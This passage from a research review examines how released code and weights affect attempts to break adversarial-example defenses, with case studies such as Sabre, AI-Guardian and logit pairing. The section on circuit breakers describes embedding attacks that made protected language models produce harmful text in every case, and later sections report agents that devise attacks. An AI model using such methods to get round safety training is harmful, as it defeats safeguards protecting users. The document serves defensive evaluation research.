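USENIX went further for 2026, saying it would reject conditionally accepted papers whose authors withheld artifacts without a satisfactory reason. This should make unexplained refusals rarer, but it won't necessarily lead more authors to release weights. The availability badge, as Olszewski and colleagues described it in 2023, required only part of the artifact to be public, so a defense paper could have earned it without releasing any weights.

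### How code stops working

Even code that once passed inspection often fails later. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026) tested 97 artifacts from ACSAC and the privacy conference PETS, some from 2020 and others from a recent year. Independent evaluators had already reproduced the main results of every artifact. The researchers generally spent up to an hour on each one and did not contact its authors.

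*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) examines 97 artifacts. Twelve were missing or lacked essential parts, and another 23 needed hardware or software that many researchers would not have. Of the remaining 62, 43 ran within an hour, but only 23 of those were easy to use, meaning they took less than ten minutes of active work. Three artifacts had stopped working within four months of their evaluation.

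Decay doesn't explain all of these failures. Conference evaluators often have help that later users lack. In their 2023 study, Olszewski and colleagues followed the published instructions for 19 artifacts that USENIX Security had evaluated a year earlier, and their findings matched the badges for 15. Some mismatches arose because the committee had access to files that the public could not download. In their follow-up, they found an availability badge on a paper whose link led to an empty repository.

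Many of the other failures happen because releases age. Research code depends on libraries that other people later change or abandon. Olszewski and colleagues found releases from as late as 2022 that relied on an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library that many older defenses also use. The follow-up found 56 broken links to repositories, more than half in papers from the previous four years.

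Aging also makes the improvement over time harder to interpret. In the follow-up, the share of papers whose code ran rose from 0.8% for 2013 to 21.0% for 2023. Most of this probably reflects growth in sharing, since the share of papers with any artifact rose from 3% to 50%. But the older code had ten more years to break, so some of it may have worked when it was new.

Authors can slow the process by recording the exact version of every library, or by packaging the program together with its software environment. Neither fully solves the problem, and Olszewski and colleagues found several such packages that no longer built. Mirkovic and Balenson propose "living artifacts", which other researchers could keep updating while the published version stayed preserved and linked.

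Updating the code of an adversarial defense risks changing the system that the paper described, because a new library might resize images or round numbers slightly differently. Maintainers would need the original weights and some recorded outputs to check that the defense's behavior had not changed.

Weights stay usable much longer than code because a checkpoint is just a file of numbers. If a defense's code no longer runs after five years, someone can write a new program to load the weights, given a description of the architecture and preprocessing. This is usually far less work than retraining the model, and they can test the program by checking whether the model reaches its published accuracy on unaltered images. A surviving checkpoint may therefore make a re-attack practical.

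Four of the ICML papers that SAI examined relied on models that are no longer available, so their results can never be rerun. The same could happen to a defense built around a company's language model, even if its authors published everything they owned, because they cannot preserve a model that belongs to someone else.

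## Which breaks depended on released artifacts

A surviving checkpoint is valuable only if attackers need it. In some published breaks, attackers worked from little more than the paper, while in others they needed code that contradicted the paper, or the exact weights behind a disputed number. Sabre, a defense from 2024, is the most informative case because its code and weights were released in stages, and Nicholas Carlini recorded what he could do at each stage.

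### What Sabre's paper showed on its own

Sabre filters an input to remove adversarial changes, then passes it to an adversarially trained classifier. IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted the paper for 2024. Diallo and Patras reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 29% against the best earlier defense.

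Anyone who knew the subject could see from the Sabre paper that something was wrong. One graph showed Sabre correctly classifying more than 60% of MNIST's handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. No classifier can do this, as Carlini (2024) explains in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so this attacker can turn every digit into the same middle-gray square, and a classifier choosing among ten digits will then be right about one time in ten.

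Just as strangely, on a set of spoken commands, Sabre was 83.57% accurate on unaltered recordings and 95.68% accurate under a 20-step PGD attack. An attacker can always leave the input alone, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Diallo and Patras replied that their filter also removes noise already in the recordings. As Carlini pointed out, though, leaving the recordings unchanged would still have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

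They accepted the gray-image argument in theory, but said it did not guarantee that any attack method would find such images. However, the attacker knows the gray image in advance and doesn't have to find it. If the reported accuracy is high only because the attack overlooked a known adversarial example, it measures the attack rather than the defense.

Still, the paper could not show how robust Sabre was at the budgets people care about (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10), because a faulty attack gives impossible numbers whether the defense is good or bad.

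### One line of code

The public code showed why the attack in Sabre's evaluation performed badly. Sabre's filter is differentiable, so an attacker can compute its exact gradient. But the evaluation code wrapped the filter in Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues invented for defenses without a usable gradient. The attack therefore used a crude estimate instead of the exact gradient.

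Carlini removed the wrapper by changing one line and reran the original evaluation. Accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.3 fell below 5%, and to 0% when he raised the attack steps from 7 to 100. On CIFAR-10 it fell to 0% at 8/255. Diallo and Patras had not supplied a trained CIFAR-10 model at that point, but they acknowledged that the attack worked.

An outsider could probably have broken this version without the code. The paper repeatedly described the defense as differentiable from end to end, so anyone who rebuilt it faithfully would have used the exact gradient by default. The code was more useful for explaining the published number, because a rebuild alone would have left it unclear whether the original authors or the outsider had made the mistake.

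Some relevant information was in neither the paper nor the code. The paper described Sabre as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but Diallo and Patras told Carlini privately that they had designed no attack for Sabre. By the paper's description, they meant that AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, did no better than PGD.

### A component missing from the paper

Diallo and Patras responded with a second version, which rounded each pixel before filtering it. They said that rounding had always been part of the defense and that they had left it out of the paper because it was not an important detail. Carlini replied that rounding had to be important if the defense failed without it.

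Rounding normally has a gradient of zero, so the new code used a special function that was supposed to be differentiable. With pixel values scaled so that one rounding step equals 1, the function returns

r(x) = ⌊x⌋ − c·x + (0 or 1)

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down, c is a small constant, and the last term decides whether to round up. Between jumps the first and last terms don't change, so the slope is −c. It should be zero or slightly positive. An attack that follows this gradient concludes that making a pixel brighter will make the rounded value darker, and moves the pixel the wrong way. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny c is enough to reverse every step. Carlini called it the most extreme gradient masking he had ever seen.

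Carlini's second break added a wrapper where this version needed one. The results on MNIST were less dramatic than before. Sabre's settings turned every MNIST pixel fully black or fully white, and the attack succeeded on 21% of images. Other researchers had reported 13% in 2017 for the same rounding alone, so Sabre seemed to add no protection beyond the rounding, which did protect the digits somewhat. When Carlini rounded to one decimal place instead, the attack succeeded every time.

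Nobody could have attacked this version from the paper alone, because the paper did not mention rounding. One of the 13 defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke in 2020 was a similar case. Its code ended by computing log(exp(y)), which equals y in exact arithmetic but makes the gradients unstable on a computer. The defense failed once they removed this step. Someone rebuilding the defense from the paper might well have left the step out and never learned why the original had looked robust.

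### The second break and the missing checkpoint

On CIFAR-10, the second break succeeded against every image, but Carlini had to use a model he had trained himself with Diallo and Patras's code. When he told them, they replied that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10 and that the defense needed a different adjustment there.

This reply may have been true, since researchers often tidy their code for release and leave something out. But it meant that the claim was now about a system outsiders could not test. Carlini had shown that the published code gave no protection, but he could not show the same for the model behind the CIFAR-10 results because he had neither the weights nor a description of the missing adjustment.

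Carlini says he emailed the authors six times over six weeks and got nothing he could evaluate. He then asked the conference's program chairs for help but still did not get the information. With the conference two weeks away, he published what he had on 6 May 2024 and promised to analyze any later version.

The authors released corrected code on 24 and 27 May, along with a trained CIFAR-10 model. Carlini broke the updated defense on 27 May. The update changed about 300 lines. The only one that mattered rounded values inside the filter to eight levels, this time with no attempt at a usable gradient, so PGD stayed at its starting point. He disabled that line while generating the adversarial examples and restored it for the final test, in which the authors' model had 0% accuracy.

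The weights alone may not explain the drop from six weeks to one day, because Carlini had been waiting for the code as well. With the new code alone, he could have trained another model and probably broken that too. The authors could then have repeated that his model was not theirs, a reply they could not make about their own released checkpoint.

### Why the fourth version could not be the original

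On 4 June the authors released a fourth version, which removed all the rounding, and said it accurately reflected the experiments in the paper. This contradicted what they had told Carlini more than once, that rounding was a necessary part of the defense and that they had accidentally left it out of the first release.

Carlini had a stronger reason than this contradiction to reject the authors' account. The paper reported 93% accuracy for CIFAR-10 under PGD. When he ran the new evaluation code unchanged on a model the authors had trained, accuracy under the same attack was 100%. He concluded that this could not be the code behind the published results. His test could not separate the code from the checkpoint, so the authors might have used this code with different weights, and Carlini suspected that they had retrained the model. In either case, an ordinary rerun was enough to show that they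 had not released what they evaluated.

Following the gradient made the model more accurate, so Carlini tried going the other way by putting a minus sign in front of the step size. Accuracy dropped to 4%, which is worse than guessing. He didn't know why the gradients pointed backwards. If retraining was the cause, only someone with these particular weights could have found the problem. He sent the altered images to the authors, who did not check them despite several requests, but anyone else with the released code and model still could.

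### AI-Guardian

A year earlier, Carlini had broken another IEEE S&P defense largely from its description. AI-Guardian relies on a hidden trick that the defender trains into an otherwise normal classifier f. Ordinary images get their correct labels. If a secret pattern Z covers certain secret pixels, the network gives a different label, chosen by a secret reshuffling P of the classes. The defended system adds the pattern to every incoming image and then reverses the reshuffling:

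g(x) = P⁻¹(f(M·x + (1 − M)·Z))

M is 1 where the original pixel stays and 0 where the pattern replaces it. Under the threat model, the attacker has f but can only query g, and does not know M, Z or P.

This paper also reported impossible figures, with attacks succeeding less than 30% of the time even when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.0, twice the full range from black to white. Carlini started work on *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) before he had the defense's code. He described the defense to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, which wrote a new implementation and then the code for his attacks on it.

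The attack recovers the three secrets in turn. To find the mask M, the attacker changes one pixel at a time. If the scores stay exactly the same, the pattern must be covering that pixel. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries, including one for comparison. The attacker can infer the reshuffling P from f, because it is unusually easy to make f switch from each class to the class that P assigns to it. Once the attacker knows M and P, gradient descent can find a pattern that reproduces the defended system's scores.

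Carlini tried this on 100 models he had trained with different secrets, and recovered the secrets perfectly each time. By then he had the authors' code and weights, so he also ran the attack on their official models. On 92% of images, the attack made the models give the wrong answer he had chosen, and it reduced their accuracy to 0%. The authors acknowledged the break.

Testing the official models added little to what he already knew. Success against 100 independently trained models is arguably better evidence about the method than success against one official checkpoint, which might be unusually weak. The final test was still worth running, because the rebuilt models would have looked suspect if the official ones had withstood the attack.

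### A defense whose authors shared it privately

In 2020, Shawn Shan and his co-authors gave Carlini the code for their defense before it was published at CCS, another leading security conference. Shan later led the work on Glaze.

Their defense trains weaknesses called honeypots into a classifier. Standard attacks tend to find these planted weaknesses first, and the resulting images produce a recognizable pattern of activity inside the network. The detector compares this activity, h(x), with a stored signature φ and rejects the image if

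h(x)·φ / (‖h(x)‖ ‖φ‖) > τ

where τ is a threshold. The authors measured detection by AUC, which is the probability that the detector finds a random adversarial example more suspicious than a random clean image. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They reported at least 0.97 against earlier attacks, and 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attack, even with a budget 6.3 times larger.

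In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) first optimized each image to fool the classifier and, at the same time, to keep the network's activity from resembling the signature. This lowered the detector's AUC to 0.46. He then worked on one goal at each step, pushing the model towards a wrong answer while it still classified the image correctly and evading the detector once the answer was wrong. This lowered the AUC to 0.02. The attack also worked when he estimated the signature instead of using the real one.

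His commentary, *Realtime Screen Recording of Breaking a Defense to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, 2020), describes in unusual detail how he used the code, which came with a trained CIFAR-10 model. Setting up took about 20 minutes, and after 44 minutes he had matched the defense paper's own attack results. After 72 minutes he had made the detector perform worse than random guessing and confirmed this on a clean copy of the original code. The whole session took under two and a half hours.

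Carlini could probably have found the attack without the package, since it amounts to gradient descent with a sensible loss. But his first successful attack used the same formulation that the authors had tried without success, and he could not explain why theirs had failed. With a rebuilt defense, the obvious explanation would have been a mistake in the rebuild. He could rule that out because he was using the authors' own system and had already reproduced their results on it.

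The defense's authors added randomness and extra layers before their paper appeared, and Carlini did not test the new version. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) attacked a version that ignores a random sample of neurons, which looks like part of the change. The attackers had converted the defense's trained models from one software library to another. To check that the conversion had not changed anything, they sent their adversarial examples to the defense's authors, who confirmed that the examples evaded the original detector.

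### The wrong weights

Releasing both code and weights can still leave a dispute open, as adversarial logit pairing shows. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) trained a classifier to give similar scores to an image and an adversarial version of it, and reported the best robustness yet on ImageNet. In the paper's comparison, accuracy was 27.9% against attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class with a perturbation budget of 16/255, up from 1.5% with ordinary adversarial training.

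Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, downloaded the defense's code and a model trained on ImageNet. Just raising the number of PGD steps in the original evaluation from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, they reduced accuracy to 0.6% and made the model predict the wrong class they had chosen for 98.6% of images.

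The defense's authors acknowledged the result, but said that the numbers in their paper came from different models, which they had not released and were investigating. So the attack did not formally test the 27.9% figure. It would be surprising if the unreleased models had held up much better under 1,000 steps, but that is an inference from one model to another, which release was supposed to make unnecessary.

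*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a model trained only on clean images, although Kannan and colleagues had mainly recommended combining logit pairing with adversarial training. Mosbach and colleagues trained that combination on a smaller version of ImageNet, using half clean and half adversarial images. It kept 13.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, compared with 9.4% without logit pairing. The method may therefore help a little, though far less than the original paper suggested. Attacking only the released model made the method look less effective than it was.

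Mosbach and colleagues had no released models for two less compute-intensive variants of the defense, so they trained their own. These were enough to expose a large weakness in one variant, logit squeezing. Its accuracy on MNIST was 70.6% under PGD with default settings, but fell to 5.0% when they used larger steps, more steps, and up to 10,000 random starting points.

### A language model with public weights

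*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breakers, a defense for language models. Roughly, the developers train the model so that its internal activity changes sharply when it begins to produce harmful text, which disrupts the answer. They released their code and two protected models.

One of their tests let attackers alter the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, instead of choosing different words. These attacks need the weights, because someone who can only type text can't make these changes. The original evaluation reported success rates of 15.7% and 9.6% against the two models.

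Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, worked in the original repository and attacked the same models. Changing the attack's search method and starting point raised its success rate to 57.2% and 51.7% on the two models. When they also generated 20 answers per request and counted the attack as successful if any was harmful, the rate reached 100% on both. That figure is not directly comparable with the original one because the attacker had more chances, but the first two changes had already raised success several times over.

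The result refutes a specific claim but is weaker evidence about how well ordinary users are protected. Schwinn and Geisler consider this threat model unrealistically strong for proprietary models and relevant mostly to open ones. The same attack also succeeded every time on three models without circuit breakers.

They thanked the developers for releasing code and models, which "considerably reduced the effort" of an outside evaluation. This suggests the evaluation might have been possible without the release. The protected models were modified versions of public ones, so outsiders could have tried to add the circuit breakers themselves, though as with any reimplementation, it would have been uncertain whether they had done it properly.

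### Breaks made from rebuilds

The 2018 study by Athalye and colleagues is the best evidence that release is not indispensable. They examined all of one conference's uncertified defenses with white-box robustness claims, whether or not the code was public.

| Defense | Complete code public | Accuracy under attack | Did the claim survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | 47% | Yes |
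| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Yes | 5% | No |
| Input transformations | Yes | 0% | No |
| Random resizing and padding | Yes | 0% | No |
| Cascade adversarial training | No | 15% | Yes |
| Thermometer encoding | No | 0% | No |
| Stochastic activation pruning | No | 0% | No |
| PixelDefend | No | 9% | No |
| Defense-GAN | No | 55% | Partly |

Four of the seven broken defenses lacked complete public code. Athalye and colleagues published their own reimplementations of all nine defenses, including the four with code. They also often used their own networks. For example, they attacked the input transformations on a different ImageNet classifier from the one in the original paper. The accuracy figures come from different datasets and budgets, and some of the broken defenses did better when combined with adversarial training.

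In the slides for their conference talk, Athalye and colleagues asked whether their rebuilds were correct. They had checked that each rebuild reproduced the original results under the original, weaker attack, and had shown their findings to the authors. They conceded that they might still be wrong, and pointed to their public code so that others could look. Comparing results is a good check because a badly built copy would be unlikely to match the published figure, but it only works if a correct copy would match. A correct rebuild of Sabre would have failed the check, since Sabre's published figures came from a bug.

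One of these breaks required nothing from the defense, a detector that uses local intrinsic dimensionality to identify adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues generated examples on the undefended classifier, choosing ones that it misclassified with high confidence, and the detector missed them. Hönig and colleagues also needed little from Glaze. They broke it without its source code, because a generic attack could exploit its flaw.

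A failed black-box attack is less reliable evidence than a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues warn that an attack developed on a substitute model needs the substitute to be very similar to the original. Training the same architecture again may not be enough, because two networks that start from different random weights can develop quite different internal features. The same researchers found that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so these attacks normally can't refute a claim of, for example, 40% robust accuracy. Attacks that query the original directly can eventually match gradient-based ones, even if the model returns only its final answer. But outsiders then need someone to keep the model running and answer a great many queries.

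### Necessary, decisive or convenient

The breaks fall roughly into three groups, according to how much they depended on a released artifact. The artifact was necessary if nobody could have made the break without it. It was decisive if outsiders could have made some version of the break anyway, but the defenders could reasonably have disputed it. It was convenient if it only saved time.

| Break | Code | Trained weights |
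|---|---|---|
| Sabre, first version | Decisive | Not needed |
| Sabre, second version | Necessary | Missing, which left CIFAR-10 in dispute |
| Sabre, third version | Necessary | Decisive |
| Sabre, fourth version | Necessary | Possibly necessary |
| AI-Guardian | Convenient | Convenient |
| Honeypots | Decisive | Decisive |
| Adversarial logit pairing | Convenient | Would have been decisive, but the authors released other models |
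| Circuit breakers | Convenient | Necessary, unless a retrained copy would do |
| Seven defenses from 2018 | Convenient | Convenient |

Several of these are judgment calls, because they depend on guesses about what outsiders would have done if less had been released. AI-Guardian's weights would count as decisive if its authors had challenged the rebuilds. Someone who thinks any competent rebuild would have failed in the same way might consider the honeypot package merely convenient.

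Attackers needed the code when it differed from the paper. An accurate and complete description would presumably have been enough for most of these attacks, but readers can't tell from the paper whether its description is accurate. Weights were more useful for settling disputes than for making attacks possible. They were seldom necessary, and no case in the table clearly depended on them.

Disputes over whose model failed do happen. Sabre said its fix was incomplete after an attack on a model that Carlini had trained, and Adversarial Logit Pairing said its numbers came from other models. But AI-Guardian accepted its break, as did 12 of the 13 teams that Tramèr and colleagues contacted. Such disputes therefore seem to be a minority, though they are the cases in which a reader most needs the original model.

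### The breaks that nobody made

All of these cases are successful attacks, so they can't show how often missing artifacts prevented one. Someone who gives up on attacking a defense because its code is missing rarely reports the attempt. The table therefore probably understates how often artifacts are necessary.

The 2018 study avoids most of this bias because Athalye and colleagues took every eligible defense from the conference. They broke three of the four defenses that had complete code. They also fully broke three of the five that didn't, and partly broke a fourth. The sample is tiny, but there is no sign that the less open defenses were stronger.

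Carlini began working on his attack on AI-Guardian before he had any code. He chose this defense because a top conference had accepted it and he thought it was obviously insecure. But he is not a typical reader. By 2024 he had broken more than 30 published defenses, and he was frustrated that so few other people were doing the same. He thought hundreds or even thousands of people had the skill, and he offered dinner to anyone who broke the next defense published at a top security conference before he did.

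Few people try to break defenses, so whether a defense gets tested at all can depend on its artifacts, even if they only make the break easier. The honeypot attack took an afternoon because the defense's developers had supplied a working package with a trained model. Without it, the attacker would have had to rebuild the defense first, and an expert who expects a defense to fail has little reason to spend time on that.

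## Whether a defense can be rebuilt without its weights

An outsider without a checkpoint can try to train the defense again. Many readers of machine-learning papers are in this position. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used an AI classifier to check what 687 NeurIPS 2025 papers had released. It found that 33% had released code, data and weights, and another 44% had released code but no weights. Whether retraining is a good substitute depends on how much compute it takes and how closely the new model resembles the old one. Adversarial training is the best test case because researchers have measured how much its results vary.

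### What adversarial training costs

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and xᵢ and yᵢ are a training image and its correct label. The inner problem is to find the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low anyway. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the training code approximates it in a loop:

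1. Take a batch of training images, often 128 of them.
2. Attack each image with k steps of PGD, using the network's current weights.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, with their correct labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch.

Each attack step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The update in step 3 needs one more of each. Ordinary training consists only of updates, so adversarial training with k attack steps takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation, or 11 times as much with 10 steps.

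In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained WideResNet-34-10, a standard network for CIFAR-10, with 10 attack steps and 110 epochs (passes through the training images). Each epoch takes 11 forward and backward passes per image, 10 for the attack and one to update the weights. That is 1,210 per image over the whole run, or about 60 million for the 50,000 training images. If classifying one image takes 13 billion arithmetic operations, a forward and backward pass together take three times as many, and an H100, a common AI chip, performs 100 trillion a second, then the run takes six or seven hours. It costs about $13 at the $2 an hour that Salunkhe and colleagues used.

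WideResNet-94-16, the network behind one of the strongest models on RobustBench, is deeper and wider. It needs seven or eight times as much computation per image, so the same training recipe would cost about $100, or about $2,000 with twenty times as many epochs. These rough estimates suggest that the cost of computation alone seldom stops a well-funded laboratory from retraining a CIFAR-10 defense, though $2,000 might be too much for a student.

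A checkpoint still saves most of the computation. A 100-step PGD attack on all 10,000 test images takes a million passes, about a sixtieth of the number in Pang and colleagues' training run. The proportion saved is smaller with AutoAttack because its last component alone can make 5,000 queries for each image that the earlier attacks failed to break.

Faster kinds of adversarial training tend to produce weaker models. Pang and colleagues also trained the same network with a one-step attack for 15 epochs, which takes about a fortieth of the computation of the full recipe. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.06%, compared with 52.19% for the full recipe. An outsider who uses the faster method to save computation is therefore testing a different defense.

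### Why two runs give different models

Running the same training code twice usually produces two different models. The network starts from random weights, the code shuffles the images into random batches, and each attack in the training loop normally starts from a random point. Researchers can fix the random seed to repeat these choices, but a chip that does many calculations in parallel may still add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding slightly. In adversarial training, the attack uses the current weights, so small differences in the weights also change the images the network trains on from then on.

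Even one run can produce many candidate models, because training code can save a checkpoint after every epoch. Which of the later checkpoints a researcher picks usually makes little difference in ordinary training, but Rice and colleagues found that it matters in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, their model reached 56.8% robust accuracy under PGD shortly after the schedule reduced the learning rate (the size of each weight update) at epoch 100. By the end of training, its robust accuracy had fallen to 48.6%, although the model was still improving on the training images. They called this robust overfitting.

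The same decline occurred on every dataset tested. On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% at the best checkpoint to an average of 14.5% over the last five epochs, and it varied a lot even among those five. Gentler learning-rate schedules did not prevent the decline and also lowered peak robust accuracy.

A paper that gives every training detail except the stopping point omits a choice that can change the result by eight points on CIFAR-10 and by more than twenty on ImageNet. Knowing that the authors kept their best checkpoint is not quite enough to reproduce the result, because it also matters how they chose it. Rice and colleagues chose theirs by its performance on the test images, which slightly inflates the result. An outsider who follows good practice and chooses with a separate set of images may get a slightly lower figure.

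Early stopping accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. Plain adversarial training matched nearly all the newer variants of the time if it was stopped at the right moment. One of these variants, TRADES, balances robustness against accuracy on unaltered images and had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%. When Rice and colleagues retrained it, the best checkpoint reached 55.9% and the last only 49.4%. A careful rebuild could therefore come within a percentage point of the published result if the rebuilders knew when to stop training.

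Later researchers have found ways to avoid the problem. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) describes a method whose best and last checkpoints were equally robust on CIFAR-10. This makes new defenses easier to rebuild, but it doesn't help with older ones, because using the new method would change the defense.

### Small settings with large effects

Pang and colleagues listed the training settings behind 21 versions of adversarial training for CIFAR-10 and found little consistency. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300 and the batch size from 32 to 256. The papers also used three values of weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update to discourage overfitting.

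They then changed one setting at a time. Weight decay had a surprisingly large effect on WideResNet-34-10:

| Weight decay | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |

Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed, which makes this kind of mistake difficult to notice. An outsider can't use that accuracy to check a retrained model, since all three of these would pass.

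The choice of optimizer, the rule for turning gradients into weight updates, also mattered. On a smaller network, switching from the usual optimizer to Adam lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.51% to 44.04%. But raising the learning rate gradually at the start of training changed the result by less than half a percentage point. An outsider trying to rebuild a defense can't know in advance which unreported settings are harmless.

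A rebuilt defense can also be more robust than the original. When Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES with a weight decay of 0.0005 instead of the original 0.0002, its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.85% to 54.64%, enough to overtake the best models then on AutoAttack's ranking. The original might therefore fail against a new attack that the rebuilt defense withstands.

These 2020 experiments cover only CIFAR-10, and Pang and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not apply to other datasets. Rebuilding a defense without its weights is probably difficult on other datasets too, since any long training recipe has settings that a paper might leave out.

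### How much the differences matter

Whether this variation is a problem depends on the size of the effect that an outsider is looking for.

| Comparison | Robust accuracy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth and fifth place on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking | | 0.38 |
| TRADES as published and as retrained by Rice and colleagues | 56.6% and 55.9% | 0.7 |
| High and low weight decay in Pang and colleagues | 52.19% and 46.43% | 5.8 |
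| Best and last checkpoint on CIFAR-10 in Rice and colleagues | 56.8% and 48.6% | 8.2 |
| Best and last checkpoint on ImageNet in Rice and colleagues | 37.3% and 14.5% | 22.8 |
| k-Winners-Take-All, as claimed and after the attack by Tramèr and colleagues | 50.0% and 0.16% | 49.8 |

The figures come from different models and attacks, so only their rough sizes are comparable. Still, training choices can produce much larger differences than those between leading defenses, and an attack that really breaks a defense usually produces a much larger difference than either.

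A rebuild is therefore enough to show that a defense collapses. The most convincing test runs two attacks on the same rebuilt model, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018. If the model keeps 50% accuracy under the original paper's attack and 0% under a new one, an unlucky training run can't plausibly explain the difference, because the weights were the same for both attacks. The original attack is needed because, as the ImageNet result shows, a badly chosen checkpoint can lose more than half its robustness without any new attack.

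Rebuilding is a poor way to check which of two good defenses is better. Suppose retrained copies of the same defense vary with a standard deviation of half a point (an invented figure). An outsider would have to train about 27 copies of each defense to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.38 points at the 5% significance level. This would show which method is better on average, but not whether the authors reported the right number for their own model.

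Researchers also need the original weights to measure small improvements in attacks. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) trained a small network to choose the direction of each attack step. Combined with a better way of choosing starting points, their attack lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack did on all 12 defended models they studied. Attacks on adversarially trained models often differ by only a fraction of a percentage point, and researchers can detect such a difference only if they run both attacks on identical weights.

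### The cost objection

Authors reasonably complain that releasing code and weights takes work. They have to clean up the code, write instructions, check the licenses of any data and models they borrowed, and find somewhere permanent to keep the files. Strangers may then email them with questions for years. Most of this effort is wasted if nobody tries to break the defense, and few people try.

Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) report in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* that only about 57% of the security releases Olszewski and colleagues examined in 2023 came with setup instructions.

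Every outsider who wants to check the paper has to do the work that its authors avoided. Heye and colleagues estimate that the 2023 study took more than eight person-years. If most of that time went on the 298 papers with code, each one took about six working days. The team was mostly trying to run existing code, so designing attacks would have taken longer.

The objection looks right when few defenses attract a serious attempt to break them. Suppose a polished release takes authors a week to prepare and saves each outsider two weeks. One serious attempt is then enough to justify the release. But if only one defense in ten attracts such an attempt, authors spend ten weeks to save outsiders two.

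Authors can reduce the work by releasing less. They already have the checkpoint, and one for WideResNet-34-10 takes up less than 200 megabytes. If uploading it with a short script that loads the model takes half a day, releasing ten defenses takes a week of work, and an attacker who tries to break just one of them still saves perhaps most of the two weeks. The objection that release takes too much work is therefore much stronger against a demand for tidy, fully documented repositories than against a demand for weights. Authors would be making a mistake if they spent their limited time tidying the code and then left out the checkpoint.

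Rice and colleagues trained over 75 models for their paper and released their code, their training logs and a selection of the models, mainly the wide networks, which took longest to train and could reach the best results. This is a sensible compromise, because outsiders can retrain the models that train faster and use the logs to check whether a new run is following the same course as the original.

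A license on the training data may prevent authors from sharing a model trained on it, and very large models are expensive to host. But large models are also the most expensive for outsiders to retrain, so releasing their weights matters more.

### AI agents that run and attack released defenses

AI agents can now do part of the outsider's work. Heye and colleagues built a tool to help artifact committees and tested it on the papers from the 2023 study. The tool gives a language model the paper, the code, any instructions, and a command line in an isolated environment. The model issues a command, reads the output, tries to fix any errors, and repeats this until the program runs or the attempt fails. The tool succeeded with 28% of the releases that people had managed to run. When it failed, it left a log of the commands and errors for a human to start from.

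The same tool uses only a paper's text to estimate how reproducible it is, and Heye and colleagues suggest that committees could screen out submissions with low scores. That would be risky for robustness claims, because a clear and thorough paper can still report the result of a weak attack.

*AutoAdvExBench* tests the more useful skill of breaking a defense. An agent receives the paper and a working implementation, and must write a program that produces adversarial images. The benchmark scores the attack automatically by running those images through the model. In March 2025, the two strongest agents broke 13% and 21% of the real defenses. In the version published that July, Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, broke 30%, and a combination of several agents broke 37%. AI models have improved a lot since then, so agents in late 2026 can probably break considerably more.

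The agents did far better on 24 defenses from a self-study course, whose code Google researchers had rewritten to be easy to analyze. Combined, the agents broke 87% of them. The two collections contain different defenses, but the size of the gap suggests that messy research code was a large part of the difficulty. Clean code may therefore help automated attackers more than human experts, who are used to messy code. That would make cleaning up code more useful, though it would become unnecessary if agents soon learned to handle messy code.

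Agents are well suited to breaking image defenses because, as Nasr and colleagues observe, the best way to attack most of these defenses has been for a person to write some code and run it. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. Such attacks need the model's weights, so a released checkpoint becomes more useful as automated attackers improve.

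### AI agents that rebuild papers

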